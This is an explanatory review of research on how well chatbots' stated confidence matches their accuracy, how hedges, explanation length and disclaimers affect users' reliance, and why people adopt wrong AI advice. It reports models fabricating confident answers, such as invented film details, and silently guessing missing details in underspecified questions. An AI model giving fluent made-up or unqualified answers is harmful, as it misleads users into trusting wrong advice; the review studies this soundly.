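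Two studies seem to disagree about how well calibrated stated percentages are, and a difference in design helps explain why. Among the chat-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the calibration error of stated percentages averaged about 0.6, twice that of P(True). Michael and colleagues found stated confidence at least as well calibrated as word probabilities in the three models where they could compare them. Michael and colleagues required the models to divide 100% among the options. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, the models rated each of four options separately, so they could rate all four as likely even though three were wrong.

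Newer models can do well on simple facts. In the September 2026 test by Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 92% of 99 trivia questions correctly and DeepSeek Flash 91%. Their stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.05 for Claude and 0.03 for DeepSeek. It also separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect. These scores are rough because the two models made only 17 errors in total. Several apparent errors also turned out to be mistakes in the answer key. Such mistakes make a model look overconfident when it was confident and right, so older studies that did not check their answer keys may have overstated overconfidence.

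Users sometimes test a chatbot by asking the same question again, but Meyer and colleagues found this less useful than asking for a percentage. When they had each model answer three more times, DeepSeek repeated its original mistake all three times for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight. A chatbot that names the same candidate four times may therefore be repeating a mistake.

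Models can also show doubt by declining to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes tests of four reasoning models on four sets of questions. In all 16 combinations, the models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong than on those they had got right. In the small open models Moon tested, abstention depended far more on how the instructions were phrased than on how sure the models were supposed to be. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions, but on 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

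### Training models to state their uncertainty

The obvious remedy is to train a model's stated confidence directly. Moon estimated the chance that a model's answer to each of about 2,300 trivia questions was right, then trained the model to output that estimate. In two of three attempts with OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, the trained model gave 29% as its confidence for about 99% of its answers. OLMo was right about a third of the time, so, like the user who rated every answer at 55%, it was roughly calibrated but had almost no discrimination. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5, which learned to use 14 different values. Even with three points off for each error, someone who acted only on answers it rated above 75% would have scored higher than someone who ignored every answer.

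Moon also trained OLMo to decide when to answer, given a threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, which it had not seen in training. With more thresholds in the training, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. A different weakness remained. After the original training, OLMo answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but more than 93% once Moon inserted the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." Users often ask for short replies, so caution that disappears when they do would not protect them much. This was one training recipe on small models, and larger developers may do better.

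A developer can instead correct a model's confidence without changing the model. Moon took each model's P(True), adjusted it to match the accuracy observed on questions with known answers, and accepted an answer only if the adjusted value exceeded the threshold. At the 50% threshold, this worked better than instructing the model to answer or abstain in all 12 versions tested. But when Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set with more obscure subjects, the models answered too often. At the 75% threshold, they did worse than if they had never answered.

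Advice usually comes in paragraphs, so a single confidence score for the whole reply would cover both solid facts and guesses. Meyer and colleagues describe earlier projects that trained models to write hedged prose that helps readers decide, or to attach a score to each statement. In their trial, DeepSeek Flash, without such training, wrote 100 short claims about people's lives and rated its confidence in each. Its ratings averaged 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those that Wikipedia contradicted. The comparison is weak because Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, but a reader is unlikely to treat a claim rated at 83% as probably false.

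All the training in Moon's experiments used questions with known answers. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but a recommendation that rests on the user's values may never have a known answer. If a chatbot says it is 80% sure that someone should take a job, it isn't clear what would have to happen in eight out of ten such cases for the figure to be right. A model could be trained to predict a specific event, such as whether the person is still glad of the choice a year later. The percentage would then be meaningful, but the person may care more about something else.

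Meyer and colleagues explicitly exclude subjective advice from their conclusions. In Moon's transfer test, a correction learned on one set of trivia failed on another, which is a reason for caution about extending such results. This kind of training could plausibly help a chatbot convey how sure it is of a candidate's voting record or the notice period in a contract. It offers much less guidance on how sure to sound when advising someone to vote for the candidate or to resign. For such advice, developers may have little to train on except raters' preferences, and the raters that Zhou and colleagues examined penalized hedging.

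## What users infer from a chatbot's wording

Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested how well people can tell from a chatbot's wording alone whether an answer is right. The 301 participants did little better than guessing, although the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

### The gap between users and models

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered four-option exam questions in ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. Each participant rated 40 of one model's answers after reading its explanations. Of the participants, 122 read explanations in the model's default style, and the other 179 read versions the model wrote to sound more or less sure.

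With the default explanations, users' ratings had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

Users also overestimated the models on the exam questions. Their calibration error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM2, while the models' own errors were 0.10 and 0.15. On the trivia questions, users were almost as well calibrated as GPT-4o (0.17 compared with 0.14), but they still could not tell which of its answers were wrong.

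Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so hard ones appeared more often than usual. GPT-4o was right on 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those that participants saw. Participants who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions. This doesn't explain the result for PaLM2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full set. It also doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence and the models' confidence were measured on the same answers.

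A more likely reason for the poor discrimination is that the explanations contained few signs of doubt. The researchers gave each model the answer it had chosen and asked it to explain that answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that fits it, which makes the explanation sound assertive. They compare this to people's tendency to overrate an option after choosing it. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain its recommendation is making much the same request, and may get an equally one-sided reply.

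### Expressions of doubt

In the second part of the study, the models began their explanations with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Different participants saw the same answer expressed with different degrees of confidence. For all three models, participants rated "somewhat sure" answers as less likely to be right than "sure" ones, and "not sure" answers as less likely still.

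The "not sure" versions differed in more than the phrase. The researchers asked the model to explain why it was unsure, so some versions also contained arguments against the answer. In a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity, then added that they might be moving in different directions. Participants may have been reacting to these arguments as well as to the phrase. In a follow-up with 81 more people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, and the results were similar.

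Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's" and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to certainty. The ranking of phrases between the two extremes is less reliable. The figure was also 68% for "I'm fairly sure" but only 52% for "I'm pretty sure", though few English speakers would say the two differ much in meaning. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase.

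Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying certainty in seven languages. Up to ten native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. Their ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful phrases higher probabilities than other readers, and Japanese speakers gave the most confident ones lower probabilities. But each language had its own set of phrases, so the difference may lie partly in what GPT-5 mini wrote. Either way, a developer who calibrates hedges for English speakers cannot assume that a translation will convey the same degree of doubt.

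### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Other answers had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", with a median of nine words. Users were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

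The extra text did not help participants spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are lower than for the default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the confident and doubtful phrases regardless of whether the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. Participants may also have lacked the knowledge to judge the reasoning. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

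*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers showed 24 working professionals GPT-5's analysis and conclusion for 15 critical-thinking problems and asked whether each response was correct. In seven cases, they had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. Participants caught an estimated 25% of these errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They also recognised correct responses slightly more often at medium length, so they were not simply rejecting more responses.

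This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Each problem had a response of only one length, and the seven errors were split among three lengths, so one or two unusually easy problems could have produced the peak. In the Irvine experiments, by contrast, different people saw the same question with explanations of different lengths. Friedman and colleagues' more robust finding is that even at the best length, participants missed nearly half the errors, although the text they were reading contradicted the conclusion.

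### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since users respond to phrases such as "I am not sure", a developer could have the chatbot use them when its model confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple rule for this. If *p* is the probability the model gives its answer, two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, determine the wording:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

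For GPT-3.5, the researchers set the thresholds at 0.65 and 0.75. The wording would therefore be "I am not sure" for an answer with a probability of 0.60, "I am somewhat sure" for 0.70 and "I am sure" for 0.80.

Nobody used a chatbot that followed this rule. The researchers simulated it with the ratings they already had, keeping only those where the participant had happened to see the wording that the rule would have chosen. If GPT-3.5 gave an answer a probability of 0.80, for example, they kept the ratings from people who had read the "sure" version and dropped the rest. The remaining ratings were better on both measures:

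| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination (AUC, higher is better)** | | | |
| Users, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Users, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Model confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

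These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. But averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, users' AUC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 0.20, both still better than with the default explanations.

Participants with exam questions also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. With the rule, they became better at judging when the model was right, but their own answers were no more accurate, because most of them knew too little about the subject to find a better answer. Suppose a participant correctly concludes that the model's answer, A, has only a 40% chance of being right. If she knows nothing else, B, C and D each have a 20% chance, so A is still her best choice even though it is probably wrong.

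Participants went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that advice is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look for better information, such as by seeing a doctor or reading a candidate's website.

### Whether newer models communicate doubt better

The three models tested in the Irvine experiments are long out of date, and a direct repeat with newer models is hard to find. Newer models are more accurate, so a user who trusts most of their answers will be wrong less often. But their wording may still be no better a guide to which answers are wrong.

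*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how well a model's wording indicates whether its answer is right when nobody asks how sure it is. Models hedged in 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. The Irvine participants' AUC with default explanations was slightly higher. The two studies used different models and questions, so the numbers are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that users' trouble telling right answers from wrong ones may be due more to uninformative wording than to careless reading.

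The same study included questions that left out a necessary detail, much like asking for the voter registration deadline without naming the state. When models answered these questions anyway, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail in only 27 of 471 answers. A user reading one of the other answers would have little reason to suspect that the chatbot had guessed the missing detail.

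The problem may not disappear as models improve. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Terranova and colleagues found that models' word probabilities were better calibrated than either their hedges or their stated percentages. Developers would probably do better to base the wording on those probabilities, as the Irvine rule does, than to ask the model to state its confidence.

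### Hedges when users can check the answer

A hedge can reduce overreliance by making people follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong. To find out whether a hedge also helps people tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow each.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, did this with 404 people in the US. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In two others, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers placed the hedges at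 random, so they were no guide to which answers were wrong. These are the estimated shares of questions that each group answered correctly:

| Group | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |

First-person hedges reduced reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on right advice, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, one not planned in advance, and needs confirmation. First-person hedges also raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could have been chance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did far worse than people who had no AI.

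A hedge on an individual answer reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice, but more on wrong advice. In the group with impersonal hedges, participants were right on 95% of questions where the AI gave a correct answer without a hedge, but on 83% where it gave a correct answer with one. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 33% to 48%. First-person hedges had similar but smaller effects. Overall accuracy when the AI was right held up because people did especially well when a correct answer had no hedge.

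These hedges made people's answers more accurate, unlike the matched wording in the Irvine experiments. One reason is that people could check what they were told. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. It also helped that the questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the right one. Decisions about a job or a vote seldom have only two options, but people usually have time to check some of the facts.

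First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future. They rated their intention to use it at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 without hedges and 3.4 with impersonal hedges. One participant called the system "very non-committal". A company that wants to keep its users would have a reason to prefer impersonal hedges, even though they did less to prevent mistakes.

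A chatbot that decides when to hedge may also hedge correct advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges that the researchers placed only on an AI partner's wrong turns had no significant effect on acceptance of its correct ones. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns, and acceptance of those turns dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong turns it hedged dropped less, from 57% to 41%, which could have been due to chance. The numbers are small, but they show why a model's ability to identify its own errors matters more than how it phrases a hedge. Without that ability, its hedges may lead people to reject good advice.

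### Percentages and highlighted words

People may not use a chatbot's confidence percentage, even though it is more precise than a hedge. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in trivia tournaments. For part of each game, a team agreed on an answer without help, saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence percentage and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. When players revised their answers, they cited the percentages in only 2.2% of decisions, and 52.3% of those decisions were right. Players much more often followed an answer that both AIs had given, or relied on their own knowledge.

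The confidence percentages were poor guides partly because different people had built the AIs, so one system's 90% did not mean the same as another's. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI gave carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%. People who compare the confidence of two competing chatbots may face the same problem.

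Gor and colleagues had no group that played without percentages, so their results do not show whether displaying them reduced reliance on wrong advice, on all advice or on neither. Players may also have used the percentages mainly on questions where they had no better information. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and others in which displaying an AI system's confidence improved people's performance. Percentages may therefore be useful if they are well calibrated and come from a single system.

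A chatbot can also show uncertainty by highlighting words to which the model gave a low probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this and two other changes to advice from GPT-4o with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, both before and after seeing the advice. The advice was good about as often as it was bad, and right answers earned a small bonus. In the highlighting group, words with a probability below about 61% appeared in pink and those below about 37% in red.

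Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice, to separate better judgement from general caution. Suppose someone follows 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.33. If a warning reduces these rates to 60% and 45%, she makes fewer mistakes because of the AI but misses more of its help, and the ratio is still 1.33. A warning that improved her judgement would raise the ratio.

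Highlighting did not significantly raise it on either task. On the logic questions, people rejected more wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less correct advice, though the second change could have been due to chance. On the bean jars, they became less willing to adopt good advice in full. Highlighting thus tended to reduce reliance on all advice. The difficulty is partly that a word's probability is not the probability that a statement is true. A model may split probability between "large" and "big" even when it assigns a high probability to the fact itself, or it may assign a high probability to a false name.

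### Making users think first

Bo and colleagues also tested advice that withheld its conclusion. It gave the reasoning on a logic question without naming the option it supported, or the steps for calculating the number of beans in a jar without the final sum, so people had to work out the answer themselves. They took significantly longer and rejected more bad advice on both tasks. But they seemed to follow less good advice on the logic questions, and fewer of them moved their bean estimates towards good advice at all. This change also reduced reliance on all advice, and people who use a chatbot to save time would probably dislike it.

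The only change that improved the ratio was a sentence added to every piece of advice, telling people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. On the logic questions, participants who saw this disclaimer followed wrong advice less often and right advice more often. On the bean jars, it did not help them judge the advice, and they just moved their estimates less towards it. This may be because people can reread a logical argument and find the flaw, but have no obvious way to verify a count of beans in a photograph. With only two questions per task, the difference could also come from the particular questions used. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

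In some conditions, participants also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. People's feeling that they have thought a decision through therefore does not reliably show that the disclaimer or the extra effort has worked.

A chatbot could also prompt thought by changing its style of argument. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, using evidence from Wikipedia. One style gave the key fact directly, another explained the logic step by step, and a third used questions about missing evidence. Two were deliberately unhelpful. One was meant to mislead people, and the other contained absurdities meant to cause distrust.

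Accuracy rose most with the step-by-step and direct styles, and the step-by-step style also encouraged more reflection. Even the two unhelpful styles produced modest gains. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people who notice bad advice examine the claim more carefully. But 65% of the claims were false, so advice that just made people more suspicious could also have raised their scores. Each style also had its own five claims, so it is hard to separate the effect of the style from that of the claims.

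The direct advice was always correct, so the study did not test whether a direct style leads people to accept errors. Its main results also combine good and misleading advice across the styles, so they do not show whether any style reduced reliance only on wrong advice.

### Explanations as evidence

Explanations might help people judge advice if they pointed to something a reader could check. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Gor and colleagues also found that players favoured explanations that contained quotations and repeated the question's words, but that understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as assessed by a language model, better predicted a right answer. This is a correlation, since the explanations came from different AIs on different questions. It still suggests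 a more selective remedy than general warnings, which is to cite evidence from the question that can expose a wrong answer or support a right one.

Well-written explanations without such evidence may do little. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a program's forecasts of one household's electricity use, with language models standing in for human readers. The explanations did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks. They also made the models less likely to notice when the program was working with abnormal data and its forecast was unreliable, which would mean more reliance on wrong advice. Because no people took part, the result is only a reason to run the same test with human participants. The evidence that explanations raised confidence is mixed. In the first task, average confidence was 3.92 out of 5 with an explanation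 and 3.81 with the same data but no explanation, a difference that was not significant.

Asking users which advice they like will not necessarily identify which advice helps them. Participants in the study by Sabouri and colleagues preferred a style that drew their attention to plausible but tangential context, although other styles improved their accuracy more.

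## Experiments in which the chatbot was usually wrong

Chatbots answer most factual questions correctly, so people who follow their advice usually do well whether or not they think about the answer. Some researchers have therefore deliberately given people wrong answers to find out how much they scrutinise what they are told.

### Declining to answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They typed their answers and could always decline by leaving the box blank or writing "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because language models often make such details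 up. They also chose a model that got almost all these questions wrong, Step 3.5 Flash, and did not show participants its name.

The five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. In Study 1a, with 314 people, those without a chatbot declined 36% of the questions, and those who could ask one declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random. The 310 people in Study 1b declined 44% of the questions without the chatbot and 3% with it.

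Study 2, with 812 people, added payments for accuracy. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The later experiments used the same payments:

| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no chatbot | Declined, chatbot | Right, no chatbot | Right, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
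| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payments, average confidence was 30 among people who didn't have the chatbot and 76 among those who did. People without the chatbot were right 28% of the time, which is close to their average confidence, while those with it were right 10% of the time. Participants rated their confidence even on questions they declined to answer, which probably lowered the average for people without the chatbot. But even if that group had rated all those questions at zero, its average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

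People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as filling in blanks. Two of the 18 stored answers (a white kit and a green turtle) would count as right under the researchers' answer key, so someone who copied them all would score about 11%. Without payments, people with the chatbot scored close to that. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked answers up elsewhere. Some of the lost accuracy may come from people who would have searched the web if they had not had a chatbot.

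### What payments changed

In Study 2, payments had no significant effect on how often people declined. They slightly reduced how often people with the chatbot asked for advice, from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9, and these people's accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. At those rates, the average participant with payments would have lost about 38 cents with the chatbot and 7 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for confidence ratings had encouraged guessing, and that people had forgotten about the money. In Study 3, with 843 people, they dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule with every question. Payments then made people decline to answer more often, both with and without the chatbot.

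The researchers had predicted that payments would have less effect on people who had the chatbot, but none of the three experiments with payments supported this. In Study 3, the share of questions people declined to answer rose with payments by nine percentage points without the chatbot and six with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also depends on the scale. As a ratio, the share rose by about a quarter without the chatbot and more than quadrupled with it, because the share with the chatbot was so low to begin with.

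In Study 4, with 853 people, the chatbot's answer appeared beside each question without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries appear above search results. People still declined only 1% of questions without payments and 7% with them, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to consult the chatbot.

The Next Web's article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mixed up figures from two studies when it reported that payments raised admissions of ignorance from 3% to 8%, against 44% without the chatbot. The 3% and 44% come from Study 1b, which had no payments, and the 8% comes from Study 3.

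### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their three experiments used seven problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

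Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Unlike the film questions, these problems contained everything a person needed to check the chatbot's answer.

In Study 1, 359 people took part in a laboratory, and 238 of them had access to the chatbot. They opened it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was programmed to be right and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. Both figures include questions on which they didn't open it.

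The chatbot caused only some of the mistakes in the 79.8% figure, because many people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions where the advice was wrong. If the advice had no effect when the chat stayed closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) when people opened it. On this rough estimate, wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one about a quarter of the times people consulted the chatbot, and most of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

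Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot was wrong on more questions.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether people would check the chatbot's answers less when rushed and more when they had a reason to be careful. In Study 2, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each question. They did worse overall than people with no time limit but followed wrong advice about as often (72% compared with 75%).

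Study 3 tested the combined effect of pay and feedback on 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, though Jones and colleagues found that people learned to discount a consistently wrong chatbot only if they received feedback. Even with pay and feedback, people got only 46% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had to answer a question without it.

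Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat and saw a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but they did not directly measure how hard people thought. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, got the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would also count as having surrendered.

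People who did better on a short reasoning test were more likely to resist wrong advice, as were those who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. The better scorers may have resisted it just because they could solve the problem and so noticed the error. People who reported more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often, but they answered the trust questions after the task, so following the chatbot may have raised their trust.

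### Advice without a single right answer

Most advice on personal decisions is longer and less clear-cut than the answer to a puzzle. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. ChatGPT had written the advice beforehand, and the researchers had secretly removed important steps from it.

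In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they did so on 81% of events. People were more likely to ask for it if they were less confident in their own planning or more confident in the AI. More than half of the plans they wrote after asking were near-copies of the advice. Plans written with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But only 15% of the plans written with advice included the step that the researchers had removed, compared with 30% of those written without it.

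People who asked for advice may have differed from those who didn't, so a second experiment randomly chose which of its 300 participants saw advice. Again, the advice made plans more complete, but people who saw it included fewer of the steps that had been removed from it (18% compared with 25%). Both differences were smaller than in the first experiment. Advice can therefore improve a decision overall while making people less likely to think of something it leaves out. Such omissions are hard to notice because the text contains no false statement to check.

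Seeing the advice also raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it raised self-confidence too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Once the researchers allowed for initial self-confidence, average self-confidence after the task did not differ between people with and without advice. The advice seems to have slightly raised the self-confidence of people who started out unsure and slightly lowered that of people who started out sure. Neither kind of confidence differed reliably when people later planned an event without advice.

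### Saved effort and fluent answers

People might accept a chatbot's answer because it saves them the effort of thinking. Some of Shaw and Nave's findings fit this explanation: people who enjoyed demanding thinking resisted wrong advice more often, as did people given pay and feedback. But it does not explain well why people with the chatbot stopped saying "I don't know" about films, since leaving a box blank takes less effort than asking for an answer, reading it and typing it in. Effort could still matter if participants felt obliged to give the researchers an answer, because the chatbot made that easier.

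Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. The stored answers were fluent and full of invented detail. In one, Monica had a 2007 Fiat 500, described as a notable part of her "practical and resourceful nature". But the experiments do not show that fluency caused the effect, because no participants saw the same wrong answers cut to a single word or given with a hedge. They also had no group that received the answers from a person or an ordinary web page, so people might have copied any answer offered to them.

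Jones and colleagues compared full conversations with a bare statement of which answer was correct, and the conversations persuaded people considerably more. This suggests that people respond to more than the answer itself. But a conversation also includes reasons and replies to objections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone.

To show that a confident tone causes reliance, researchers have to change the tone and keep the answer the same, as Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues did. In the experiments with film questions, reasoning problems and event plans, researchers did not vary the tone this way. Those experiments show how readily people adopt wrong or incomplete advice, but not how much less readily people would adopt it if the chatbot sounded unsure.

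### Whether it is reasonable to defer

A third explanation is that people follow chatbots because chatbots are usually right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophical case for doing so, known as the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often if you adopt its answers outright instead of mixing in your own judgement.

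The results of Shaw and Nave give this argument some support. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot got 71.0% of questions right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If *q* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, having it improves accuracy when

$$71.0\,q+31.5\,(1-q)>45.8,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>0.36$$

The chatbot was right on about half the questions, so people did slightly better overall with it than without it (about 51% right), despite following most of the wrong advice they saw. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have got about 67% right, assuming they consulted and followed it at the same rates. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy.

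Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what a person has reason to expect, and participants had no feedback showing that this chatbot was unusually bad. The paper prints leading models' sample answers to the same six questions. By its answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. An average confidence of 76 would have been roughly justified for someone using either model.

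The payments are weaker evidence against this view than they might seem. With 10 cents to gain or lose, a person can expect to make money by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. The same threshold applies to a language model that loses one point for each error. Participants who had both the chatbot and payments reported an average confidence of 74, so most of their decisions to answer made sense given their mistaken trust in the chatbot.

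Some of the evidence is harder to explain as sensible deference. People who received payments learned nothing from them about the chatbot's accuracy, yet they asked it less often and got more answers right. Some of them must have had knowledge or doubts that they would otherwise have ignored. Someone who remembers the kit from the film also has a good reason to reject a different answer from a chatbot.

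Lange accepts the track-record argument only in part. He thinks people should treat a reliable AI system's answer as one strong reason among others, and should normally defer to it. He makes exceptions if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if there are signs of bias or repeated error, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if the person knows something relevant that the system has probably not considered. These conditions are hard to apply for an ordinary user, who may not know where a chatbot has proved reliable.

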